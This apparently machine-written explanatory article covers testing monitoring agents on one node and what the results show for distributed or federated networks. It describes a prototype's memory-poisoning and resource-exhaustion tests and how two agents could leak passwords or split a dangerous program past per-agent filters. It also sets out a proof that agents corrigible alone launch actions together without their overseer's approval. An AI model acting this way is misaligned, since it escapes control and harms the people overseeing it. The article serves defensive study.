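# Single-node testing of autonomous monitoring agents and what it shows about distributed and federated deployment

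## Monitoring agents, nodes and networks, and the test that raised the question

A monitoring agent is software that reads data from a computer system, checks it for problems, and reports or acts on what it finds without waiting for a person. Organisations use such agents to watch for intrusions, overloaded machines and failing links. Developers often test them on one machine, which is cheap and easy to repeat, and then propose them for networks where dozens or thousands will run at once, sometimes in organisations that do not fully trust one another. Further tests are needed to find out whether a result from one machine holds on such a network.

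A small firm might run a monitoring agent on its only file server. Every few seconds, the agent records how many packets (the small units in which networks carry data) arrive, which addresses they come from, and how long replies take. One night, a laptop in the building tries to connect to several thousand of the server's ports (the numbered entry points for its services) within a minute. The agent compares this with the server's usual traffic and classifies it as a port scan, which attackers often run before a break-in. It alerts the administrator, blocks the laptop's address for an hour, and writes the event to a history file so that it will record suspicious traffic for longer next time.

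Inference, the step from the agent's data to its verdict, is only one of the places where the agent can fail. A correct verdict can arrive too late to be useful, or it can lead the agent to block a laptop that the IT department was using for a scheduled security check.

Most of this is old. Intrusion detection systems automated the collecting, judging and reporting, and intrusion prevention systems added the acting, for instance by changing a firewall's rules. NIST, the US standards institute, last issued final guidance on both in 2007, in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. It released a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it, and later retired the draft because the comments it had gathered no longer fitted current technologies or threats.

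Monitoring software has become more adaptive. *Autonomic Networking* (Behringer, Pritikin et al., 2015) distinguishes automatic processes, which follow rules people wrote in advance, from autonomic ones, which adjust themselves when the environment changes. An agent that changes its own settings based on its history is closer to autonomic. This already complicates testing, because two copies that start out identical will behave differently after a month at different sites.

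### One node and many

A node is one machine, cluster or site on which a monitoring agent runs. In a single-node test, everything under test runs on one node. Several agents may still run on that node and pass work to each other, so "single-node" does not mean "single-agent".

In a distributed deployment, agents on many nodes exchange messages and have one owner. Coordination is how they exchange reports, reach agreement, divide work and avoid conflicting actions. Agents can coordinate directly or through a controller, a central program that collects their reports and looks for patterns across nodes. The topology is which agents can send messages to which others. For example, if every agent exchanges messages only with a controller, the topology is a star.

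A local property depends only on one agent's inputs and outputs. Whether the agent flags a given recording of a port scan is a local property, and one machine is enough to check it. A network property depends on several agents together, such as whether they agree or how many false alarms they raise in total. For example, one of Behringer and colleagues' design goals is that the network should report a failure once even when many systems observe it, which requires the systems to compare their observations. Otherwise, if fifty agents each correctly report the same broken link, the administrator gets fifty messages.

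Monitors can also report nothing because a problem is visible only across the network. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from customer service, where each group of AI agents has its own monitoring. The general support agents resolve 84% of their cases without help and the account management agents 69%. Each figure is normal for that group, so neither monitoring team finds anything to report. Meanwhile, one customer's problem goes from general support to the technical agents, on to account management, back to technical and back again to account management. Each handover looks ordinary to the group that makes it, so only someone who can follow the case across the groups will notice that it is going in circles.

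Single-node figures give a starting estimate for a network. The independence prediction is the network result calculated from those figures on the assumption that agents do not affect each other and err independently. Suppose one agent misses 10% of attacks, and two copies of it watch the same traffic. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks will get past both. But copies of the same software tend to miss the same attacks, and in the worst case the pair misses the full 10%. The generalisation gap is the difference between the measured network result and the independence prediction. Here it could be as large as nine percentage points.

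Measuring that gap requires a network, and few developers can get access to a real one, so they build substitutes. Emulation runs the real agent software on artificial nodes, often all on one machine. Simulation replaces the network, and sometimes the agents too, with a model. Either can include a network partition, a fault that splits the nodes into groups that cannot reach each other. On a live network, the cautious option is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live data and the software records its actions without carrying them out. In the file server example, the log would show the laptop as blocked, but it would stay connected.

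### Two meanings of "federated"

The older meaning of "federated" is about ownership, and it does not require members to train anything together. Sheth and Larson (1990), in *Federated Database Systems for Managing Distributed, Heterogeneous, and Autonomous Databases*, used the word for databases, possibly of different kinds, that cooperate but stay autonomous. Lee, Bohn and Michel (2020), in *The NIST Cloud Federation Reference Architecture*, apply the same idea to cloud computing. In their architecture, separate organisations share chosen resources under common rules about who may join, how members prove their identity and who governs the arrangement. In one worked example, an administrator sets up a federation for disaster response, and an administrator at another site decides to join and adds that site's information.

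The newer meaning comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term federated learning for training one shared model from updates computed at each node, without moving the raw data. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device improves the model on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data, and starts another round. McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, which hold private photographs and messages. For monitoring agents, the private data would be traffic records, which can reveal a good deal about an organisation and the people in it.

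Shared training and separate ownership can each exist without the other. A retailer might use federated learning across its own hundred shops because the links to head office are too slow to carry raw traffic. Two separately owned hospitals might send each other alerts while running unrelated detection software, with no shared training. The term federated deployment covers both cases, since it means agents on nodes that keep their own raw data, often under separate owners, and share only reports or model updates. A tester has to know which case applies, because evidence that the retailer's shared model trains well has no bearing on whether one hospital will act on another's alert.

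### The 2025 prototype and its two tests

In August 2025, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu of Texas Tech University published *Securing Agentic AI*, which describes a network monitoring agent they built around a large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots. They tested the agent on a single node and named this as a limitation of their work.

The agent has seven modules. One captures packets, one tracks performance (delay, variation in delay, use of bandwidth), and one looks for known attack patterns and unusual behaviour. The language model takes in their output and past events, summarises the situation and plans remedies. A reporting module writes the logs. A control layer carries messages between the agent and its operators, who can accept or override its decisions on a dashboard. The agent keeps a file of past attacks, which a tuning component uses to set how long the agent should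 record traffic when something looks wrong. Zambare and colleagues concede that some decisions, such as when to escalate an alert, still follow simple fixed rules rather than coming from the model.

The system looks like one monitoring agent from outside, but its console log shows two. In the log, a performance agent detects a rise in delay from about 23 milliseconds to about 441, reports that it is coordinating with its team, and starts a 32-second recording. A security agent then searches the recording for attacks. The test therefore ran on a single node but included two agents and some coordination between them. This coordination was easy because both agents used the same recording on the same machine, so no network fault could disrupt their communication.

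The group was looking for weaknesses and did not set out to measure accuracy. It listed ten threats using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the surrounding people and other agents. It marked each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, then multiplied the three marks to get a risk score. The group tried out two of the threats, exhausting the agent's computing resources, which scored the maximum of 27, and poisoning its stored knowledge, which scored 9.

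To test resource exhaustion, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a system unusable by overloading it. They ran the replay five times at 10,000 packets per second and logged processor and memory use every second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every 7 to 8 seconds. During the replay, the interval grew to more than 13 seconds, and processor and memory use rose.

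The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect. In one passage the interval grows "about 13 times", which would mean an update every 91 to 104 seconds. Elsewhere it rises from 7 or 8 seconds to 13, a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, so "13 times" looks like a slip for "13 seconds". Another passage mentions 5 to 6 seconds, which could be a different baseline or the delay added to the original 7 or 8. The safest reading is that updates took nearly twice as long. The test is also harder to repeat because the paper first describes a replay of GoldenEye, a tool that ties up web servers with requests, and later refers to an ICMP flood, which is a different attack. If the replay tool ran on the same machine as the agent, as a single-node set-up suggests, some of the load came from the tool itself.

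In the poisoning test, the researchers added 20 false entries to the history file that serves as the agent's memory, each recording a severe attack that had never happened. The tuning component chose a reasonable recording time when the history was clean, 34 seconds in the paper's example, but the false entries led it to infer a hostile environment and lengthen the recordings in proportion. The files became very large, the detection modules took longer to process them, and processor and memory use rose. Tampering with the history had caused resource exhaustion without any change to the program's code. Because the researchers edited the file by hand, the test shows what happens once an attacker can write to it, but not how hard it is to gain that access.

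Both findings are believable because they concern local properties. Adding a second node could not change the fact that this agent slows down under load or relies too heavily on its history file. The findings are also narrower than the claim that the agent works on one node, because the group's summary of the two tests lists delays, processor and memory load, longer recordings and bigger files, but not how often the verdicts were right.

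Zambare and colleagues write that testing on a single node is good for checking local threats and verifying that inference is correct, but does not help the agent to generalise its behaviour alongside other agents to distributed or federated settings. Since no test makes an agent generalise, the sensible reading is that the test leaves open whether the behaviour would carry over, rather than showing that it would not. For future work, they propose ways for agents to reach consensus, reason in a federated manner and model how far they can trust one another. The same group was already working with several nodes, as *NetMoniAI* (Zambare, Thanikella and colleagues, 2025) shows.

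Their test did not cover multi-agent exploitation, in which one agent misleads others through shared memory or through the rules by which they coordinate. That threat scored 18 on their own list, joint second out of ten and twice the score of the poisoning threat they did test.

### What one node leaves out

Six things are missing from a test like this one, and each can change the result.

- Other data: McMahan and colleagues took it for granted that one phone user's data will not represent all users, and there is no reason to expect one server's traffic to represent a whole network's.
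- Messages between machines can go missing, arrive twice or be forged, and the prototype's channel is still unencrypted in places, which matters far more once reports leave the machine.
- Delay adds up, because an update that is already 13 seconds old when it leaves a busy node reaches the controller later still, alongside fresher ones from quiet nodes.
- Disagreement hardly arises when every agent works from the same recording, whereas agents at two sites can reach opposite verdicts on one event and both have good local grounds.
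- Shared resources, such as a common link or a language model that all the agents query, can turn one agent's longer recordings into a slowdown for everyone.
- Other owners bring their own alarm thresholds, their own rules on what they may disclose, and the right to ignore a neighbour's warning.

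## Working out what a single-node pass supports

Before running more tests, a tester should write down what people will expect of the deployment, one claim at a time. Each claim should be specific enough to turn out false, such as "The agent flags any scan that touches 1,000 ports within a minute," rather than something as vague as "The agent works."

Each claim belongs in one of three groups. It is about a local property if switching off every other agent could not change whether it is true. It is about a sum over nodes if it concerns a total to which each agent would contribute the same amount whether or not the others were running. Any other claim is about interaction between agents. Sums and interactions are both network properties, but single-node figures can establish a claim about a sum if they come from enough different nodes.

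For a company with 200 nodes, six claims might sort like this:

| Claim | Group | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent flags a scan that touches 1,000 ports within a minute | Local property | Trials on one node |
| The agent raises an alert within 10 seconds while its node receives 10,000 packets a second | Local property | A load test on one node, with the load coming from another machine |
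| All the agents together raise fewer than 100 false alarms on an average day | Sum over nodes | The total of the nodes' false-alarm rates |
| The agents' reports fill less than 5% of the link to head office | Sum over nodes | The total of the nodes' report traffic |
| No two agents change the shared firewall's rules at the same time | Interaction | A proof about the protocol, or a test with several agents |
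| No agent blocks a staff laptop before the administrator approves | Interaction | A proof about the agents' permissions, or a test with several agents |

Some of these claims are less secure than they look. The claim about the link relies on adding up each agent's traffic, which works only while the link has spare capacity. Once the link fills up, reports time out, agents resend them, and each agent's traffic depends on the others'. The claim about approval may also fail when there are other agents, even though it concerns only one agent, one laptop and one administrator, because an agent that weighs consequences may stop waiting for approval if it expects other agents not to wait.

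### Counting clean trials

An agent that flags all 300 scans in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because an agent that misses one scan in 500 would pass the same test more than half the time. The result is useful for estimating how high the miss rate could be before a clean pass became surprising.

If the agent misses a fraction p of scans, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 300 trials with no misses, the bound is just under 1%, so the strongest claim the test supports is that the miss rate is below 1%.

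*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule when they had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the rule overstates the upper limit on the failure rate, but the exact limit is still high. Five clean runs, the number of replays in the 2025 prototype's load test, would only rule out failure rates above 45%.

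Work on AI testing has since used the rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean trials, and the same formula gives nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark plan for agents that act on networks, uses the rule to set its sample size. It requires a few hundred runs for every combination of conditions to claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs, so a test with ten combinations needs a few thousand.

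A low miss rate on one node can mean many misses across a network. If each of the 200 nodes sees ten scans a day, "below 1%" still allows up to 20 missed scans a day. Supporting a limit of one a day would take 6,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A developer who repairs the agent after a miss must start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

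Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change our beliefs about the failure rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run of 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to decide between them. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 458 clean trials shift the odds by a factor of ten toward the lower rate. Clean tests are therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

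All this arithmetic assumes independent trials, and testers can easily overcount them. If a tester replays one recording 300 times, a detector with fixed rules will return the same verdict every time, so the replays amount to one trial. A language model may answer differently on each replay, in which case the test measures how often it misses that one scan. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in the safety reports of large AI developers. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can go straight into a formula for independent trials. According to the same audit, a reported 0% without a denominator may not mean zero failures, since two in 500 also round to 0%.

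An agent's memory can also let one trial affect the next. The 2025 prototype, for example, set its recording time from a file of past attacks. Wiping the file between trials makes them independent, but then the result applies to an agent with no history, and the deployment will have such agents only on its first day. A reasonable compromise is to save several realistic histories and start each trial from one of them.

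The bound also covers only conditions like those in the sample. Results from three hundred fast scans are no evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker who tries one port an hour. Besides enough trials, Kaur requires that test inputs resemble those in deployment and that good results extend beyond the particular items tested. More trials of the same kind help with neither requirement. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports a similar limit in statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks. Its certificates depend on assumptions about how results transfer to new settings. Audits do not test those assumptions, and changing them can change the certified figure a great deal.

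Applying the rule to nodes rather than scans shows the limit of a single-node test. Suppose the claim is that the agent works at nearly all of the company's 200 sites. Each site is then one trial, and a single-node test covers only one. With n = 1 the exact bound is 95%, so even if the tester picked the site at random, a pass only rules out that the agent fails at more than 95% of sites. Running more scans at the same site doesn't change this bound. Lowering it to 5% takes passes at 59 randomly chosen sites, or somewhat fewer if there are only 200 in total.

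### Predicting the network from one node

Even a well-supported single-node figure is only an input to a prediction about several agents. Suppose five copies of an agent watch the same events, and each is right 98% of the time when tested alone. The independence prediction is that all five will be right about the same event 90.4% of the time (0.98^5). If a network test finds all five right only 70% of the time, the generalisation gap is 20.4 percentage points.

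Blind spots shared by the copies cannot explain this gap. If each agent is still wrong on 2% of events, at least one is wrong on at most 5 × 2% = 10% of events, a maximum reached only if their mistakes never overlap. So all five must be right on at least 90% of events. Overlapping mistakes raise that figure, up to 98% if the agents always fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality, the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, to combine safety guarantees when the dependence between them is unknown.

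Shared error is a problem when the deployment needs only one agent to be right, as when two copies watch the same traffic for attacks. The tester therefore has to check whether the claim requires every agent to succeed or only one before interpreting a gap.

A measured 70% means the individual agents have become worse. On 30% of events at least one agent is wrong, so the five error rates add up to at least 30%, and the average agent is wrong at least 6% of the time instead of 2%. Either the conditions have changed or the agents are affecting one another. To find out which, the network test has to record each agent's inputs, incoming messages, memory and verdicts.

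The tester first scores each agent's accuracy from its local log. If every agent still scores 98%, the agents are judging correctly and the loss occurs afterwards, for instance because the controller counts late reports as wrong. If accuracy has dropped, the tester restores an agent's saved memory on an otherwise idle machine and replays the events it got wrong, without the messages from other agents. If the agent is wrong again, it cannot handle the data, which points to changed conditions. If it is now right, the tester repeats the replay with the saved messages included. An error at this stage means that another agent's message misled it. If the agent is right both times, the likely causes are delay, load or competition for a shared resource, because the replay removed them. An agent built on a language model needs several replays of each event, since a single different answer could be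 chance.

The tester has to assess shared error last, using the new accuracy figures. If each agent's accuracy has dropped to 93.1%, independent errors predict 0.931^5, or 70%, which fully accounts for a measured 70%. If each agent's accuracy has dropped to 75%, independent errors predict only 24%. A measured 70% would then mean that the agents mostly fail on the same events, which the first calculation did not show.

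The prediction has its own margin of error. If the 98% comes from six mistakes in 300 trials, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 95.7% to 99.3%. Raising those bounds to the fifth power gives a predicted range of roughly 80% to 96%. A measured 85% falls within that range, so it would not be evidence of a gap, and a tester who expected exactly 90.4% could waste time looking for an interaction that does not exist.

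### When a proof can replace a test

Tests sample the possible situations, whereas a proof covers all of them. A proof can replace a test when the property is exact, the description of the software is complete, and the assumptions about everything outside the software hold. For example, "no two agents change the firewall's rules at the same time" is exact enough to prove, but "the agents respond sensibly to attacks" is too vague.

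Checking several agents together takes much more computation as their number grows. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that have limited memory and send each other numbers. A program can always decide whether a group of such agents will ever take a forbidden action, because the group must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state. But the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent. If one agent has 10,000 possible states, five have up to 10,000^5, or 10^20.

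Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by checking each agent separately, against a description of how the others behave. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) cites Jones (1983) as an early source. For example, a small firm might run two agents, a detector and a blocker. The detector watches traffic and sends requests to block addresses. The blocker controls the firewall and carries out the requests. Whenever the administrator changes the list of protected addresses, which includes the payroll server, the blocker sends the detector the new list. The firm wants a proof that the firewall never blocks a protected address.

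1. The tester writes a contract for each agent. The detector assumes that every list it receives is complete, and guarantees that it never asks to block an address on the latest list it has. The blocker assumes that no incoming request names a protected address. It guarantees that it blocks only what the detector requests, and that it sends out complete lists.
2. The tester checks the detector alone, with a stand-in for the blocker that can send any complete list at any time.
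3. The tester checks the blocker alone, with a stand-in for the detector that can send any request the assumption allows.
4. The tester checks that each agent's guarantee is strong enough to justify the other's assumption.
5. Because each agent relies on the other, the tester also has to rule out a circular argument. It is enough to show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each agent's next step relies only on what the other has done so far. Both guarantees then hold at every later step.

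In this example the fourth step fails. Suppose the detector sends a request to block the payroll server just before noon, the administrator adds that server to the list at noon, and the request arrives just after. The detector has kept its guarantee, since the server was not on the latest list it had, but the blocker has received a request that it assumed would never come. Both agents would pass their separate checks, and the pair would probably also pass a test on one machine, where messages arrive almost instantly.

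The fix is to have the blocker consult its own list when it blocks. The property then depends only on the blocker, with no assumption about the detector, so one node is enough to check it. Such a redesign is often more useful than the finished proof.

Contracts can also be statistical, as in Bensalem and colleagues' scheme, where each contract holds with some probability. If the detector meets its contract 99% of the time, and the blocker meets its own in 99% of those cases, then both hold about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). The blocker's figure must come from requests that the detector really produced, not made-up ones. Bensalem and colleagues designed their scheme for three layers of checks around one agent. They describe extending it to several agents as the most important unfinished work, and they have no settled way to estimate the probabilities from runs that depend on each other.

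A contract protects only against the problems its writers anticipated. Spera proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if the capability requires two ingredients and each agent has one. For example, a monitoring agent that can read stored passwords but has no outside connection could leak them through a second agent that can send files outside but has no access to passwords. Spera admits that the mathematics is not new. The practical evidence comes from 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems combined several tools. Of these tasks, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more ingredients at once. None of this is specific to monitoring, and Spera has a commercial interest because a provisional patent covers the method.

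This kind of failure is also hard to detect in a federated deployment. Franco and Gershenson construct two agents that split a dangerous program. One runs the first part and sends the result to the other, which runs the rest. If each agent's owner inspects only that agent's requests, even a perfect filter will let both parts through, because neither part is dangerous by itself. Someone who could read both sets of requests might notice the danger.

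### Proofs for networks of any size

A proof about five agents does not automatically cover six. Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents at once. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can do this in general, even when each agent has a finite number of states.

One of Franco and Gershenson's constructions helps to explain why. They arrange simple agents in a row. Each agent holds one letter, exchanges letters with its two neighbours, and looks up its next letter in a small fixed table. The row behaves like a computer's memory, with the letters as its contents, and a longer row has more memory. Deciding whether a row of any length ever reaches a forbidden state is then like deciding whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a particular line, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can always do that. A tester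 could check each agent completely in a moment, but those checks would not establish what the row will do.

The result rules out a method that works for all networks, but methods can still exist for restricted designs. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that some ring networks have a cutoff, a small size at which checking a property shows whether it holds for every larger size. In their rings, identical processes pass a token (a marker that gives its holder permission to act) in one direction around the ring. For a property about any two processes, such as "these two never act at the same time", checking a ring of four is enough.

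A company could use this for the shared firewall. Its agents would pass a token around a ring, and only the agent holding it could change the rules. After checking a ring of four, the company would know that no two agents in a ring of 200 ever change the rules at the same time. This guarantee would cover only the design in the theorem. If a node crashes while holding the token, the agents either wait forever or need some way to create a new one, and a replacement procedure can leave two tokens in circulation. The cutoff of four no longer applies once the company adds such a procedure, or once the token carries messages such as a list of recent alerts.

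The tester also needs to prove that every agent that asks for the token eventually gets it, because a network in which no agent ever acts would satisfy the property about the firewall. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, warns that even if each agent is safe by itself, large groups of agents can run into deadlock, where agents wait for each other forever, or livelock, where they keep reacting to each other without making progress. In a deadlock, for example, one agent might hold the firewall and wait for the switch while another holds the switch and waits for the firewall.

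### What survives when the agent is a language model

Agents built on language models break most of these assumptions. Nobody can write out a usable table of what such an agent will do in each state. Two copies stop being identical once their histories differ. A supplier can replace the model after the proof is finished. As Sifakis points out, agents also join and leave, and they send each other messages in ordinary language, whereas existing theory mostly deals with fixed formats. Randomness is less of a problem, because a proof can treat each random choice as another input and cover all the possibilities.

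A company can still prove things about the software around the model. It can put a small conventional program, the permission layer, between the model and the network, and assume that the model might produce any output at all. The permission layer might accept only commands to report an event, request a block or release a block. It could refuse to block protected addresses, end every block after an hour, allow at most ten blocks a day, and pass on changes to shared rules only while its node holds the token. Because the program is short and has fixed rules, a verification tool can check it against every possible model output. The company then knows that no agent will ever block a protected address, such as the payroll server, by this route, whichever model it uses. The company still needs testing to find out whether the permitted blocks hit attackers or innocent laptops.

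The commands must be few and simple. Franco and Gershenson prove that no filter can recognise every program that does the same thing as a given dangerous one. A permission layer that tries to inspect whatever code the model chooses to run will therefore always miss some dangerous programs or block some harmless ones. A layer that accepts only three fixed commands avoids this problem.

Bensalem and colleagues' survey of existing tools suggests that the approach is practical. Agent-C, which turns rules about the order of actions into logic and checks them as the model writes its output, followed its rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks. AgentSpec, which enforces rules people write in a small special-purpose language, prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. ShieldAgent extracts its rules from policy documents automatically and recovers 90.1% of them, which leaves about one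 in ten unenforced. Getting a complete set of rules therefore seems harder than checking them. Bensalem and colleagues add that rules about a request cannot establish whether the system's surroundings still match those it was designed for. That requires a separate check at the time of action.

### Agents that wait alone and act together

The sixth claim in the table was that no agent blocks a staff laptop before the administrator approves. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can be incorrigible as a group.

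The analysis starts with a model of one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Only the human knows how much good or harm the action would do, but the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the agent waits, the human will probably stop a harmful action but may also stop a good one. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. When its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this happens exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent therefore defers if it is unsure enough of its own judgement compared with the human's.

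Agrawal and colleagues then add another agent. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times that of campaign 2.

When the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. When the other agent acts, each prefers to act. Agent 1 expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting, and agent 2 expects 0.10 and 0.03. If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent that by launching its own campaign. The only stable outcome, where neither agent would do better by changing its choice alone, is that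 both launch without asking.

The result does not depend on the margin in favour of waiting being as small as 0.01. Each agent decides based on how much its action adds when the other agent is already acting, and the same formula applies to that quantity. For agent 1 it has a mean of 0.384 and a limit of 0.16, and for agent 2 a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so both are well past the point where they stop deferring. By the same formula, mutual acting is stable whenever each agent values its own campaign at between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's at the negative of that amount. Throughout that range, each agent would pass a corrigibility test when tested alone.

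The theorem applies when there is one overseer and everyone receives the same real payoff, so the agents differ only in their beliefs. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know what each other believes, do not learn during the game, and can act without permission. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility is enough for any number of agents if the joint value is simply the sum of the separate values. But adding a fixed bonus of 0.15 for acting together is enough to make an agent with a mean of 0.4 incorrigible, because it raises the mean to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

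For monitoring agents, that exception is a rough guide to which cases to worry about. If one agent wants to block a laptop in Leeds and another wants to restart a printer in Oslo, the values probably add up, and a single-node test of whether an agent waits for approval is informative. If two agents each want to cut one of the two links to the same server, the values don't add up, because cutting both links takes the server offline.

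An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to monitoring, in which two countries' systems watch for cyberattacks. If both systems wait for approval, each side gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and by these figures a system should act once its estimate of the chance that the other will act exceeds two-thirds. Agrawal and colleagues rightly present this as an illustration outside their formal model, because it has two overseers with different interests. Federated deployments often have that structure too, and they expect more overseers to make matters worse, but they have not proved it.

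So far the result is purely mathematical. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites it when discussing cases in which AI agents coordinated without permission, but none of those cases tests the model, and Anderson's employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation, also employs Hammond. The result does not apply to an agent that follows a fixed rule to ask first, because such an agent does not compare expected values. It applies to agents that weigh outcomes and can bypass the administrator. A permission layer that refuses every block without a signed approval prevents that bypass, and the company can prove this by checking one node's software.

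## Checking the detector at other nodes and under federated training

A permission layer limits what an agent can do, but the agent still has to recognise attacks at every node where it runs. Developers often train and test the detector, the part that turns data into a verdict, on data from one place. Whether it works elsewhere depends only on inference, so a tester can check this before any agents exchange reports.

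### Why a detector can fail at the next node

The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) lists four ways in which nodes' data can differ. The inputs may differ, as when one server carries X-ray images and another carries payroll files. The share of attacks may differ, because outsiders probe a public website often but rarely reach an internal print server. The same input can mean different things at different nodes. For example, a large upload at 2 a.m. may be the nightly backup at one site but data theft at another. Some nodes also have far more data than others, which matters when they train a model together.

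A good detector can raise mostly false alarms at a node simply because attacks are rare there. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless connections at every node. At a node where one connection in ten is an attack, 91% of its alarms are real, but where one in a thousand is an attack, only 8% are.

Most studies summarise a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect detector scores 1, while one that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the traffic is attacks and 0.18 if a tenth is. An F1 score from a new node therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that flagging everything would get there.

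### Testing every detector at every node

The basic tool is a table with a row for each node where a detector was trained and a column for each node where it was tested.

1. Each node labels some of its own traffic as harmless or hostile, using the same input features as the others, and sets aside the most recent part for testing.
2. The tester trains one detector at each node and then fixes everything about it, including the alarm threshold.
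3. The tester runs every detector on every node's test data, with attacks as common as they really are at that node.
4. Each cell records recall, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless traffic flagged) and F1.

Developers usually publish the results on the diagonal. The other cells show how a detector performs when a company ships it from one site to another.

A company that trains on many sites and then opens a new one needs a different test, called leave-one-node-out testing. The tester trains on every node but one, tests on the node left out, and repeats this for each node. The report should give the worst node's result beside the mean. If 19 nodes have a recall of 95% and one has 10%, the mean is still 91%. The report should also give the number of attacks behind each figure, since a node with only four attacks can have the worst result by chance.

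Two shortcuts undermine these tests. The first is adjusting the detector for the node that is supposed to test it. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports "cross-dataset generalization" from 99.84% accuracy on one dataset and 95.30% on another, but its developers changed the loss weighting and oversampling for the second. Those are training settings, so the result shows only that the design can be trained separately on each dataset. The second shortcut is using different features for tests within a network and tests across networks. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses each dataset's full features within a network but only the seven shared features across networks, so a drop in performance could come from the new network or from the missing features.

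### What cross-network tests have found

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) filled in the smallest possible table, using recordings from two networks, one built in Australia (UNSW) and one in Canada (CIC). Both sets of recordings had the same 29 features and equal numbers of harmless and hostile connections. They tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained further on traffic records written out as text. Each cell gives the F1 score for XGBoost, then for RoBERTa.

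| Trained on | Tested on UNSW | Tested on CIC |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.812 / 0.658 |
| CIC | 0.073 / 0.060 | 0.978 / 0.975 |

The diagonal results alone make the two detectors look equally good and nearly perfect. RoBERTa's 0.658 is slightly worse than the score for flagging everything, since half the traffic is hostile. It flagged 38,780 of 50,000 harmless connections. In the other direction, when trained on Canadian traffic and tested on Australian traffic, both detectors flagged almost nothing and caught under 4% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the Canadian attacks are mostly floods, so the detectors learned to look for high volume and missed the quieter Australian attacks, but they did not check this by attack type.

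Even XGBoost's 0.812 is probably too high an estimate for a new site. Atif and Ali tried three sets of features, which scored between 0.9966 and 0.9972 on the home network and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.81 on the other one. They kept the third because it transferred best, so data from the test network helped to choose the detector. A company about to open a new site could not have chosen this way, and the home results would not have shown which set to keep.

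Small detectors meant for industrial equipment also performed badly on networks they weren't trained on. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four of them on one network and tested them on two others without retraining. With attacks at their natural frequency, F1 fell from about 0.97 to 0.18–0.28 on one test network and 0.09–0.13 on the other. In the latter, 7.3% of traffic was hostile, so flagging everything would have scored 0.136, slightly above the best detector's 0.134.

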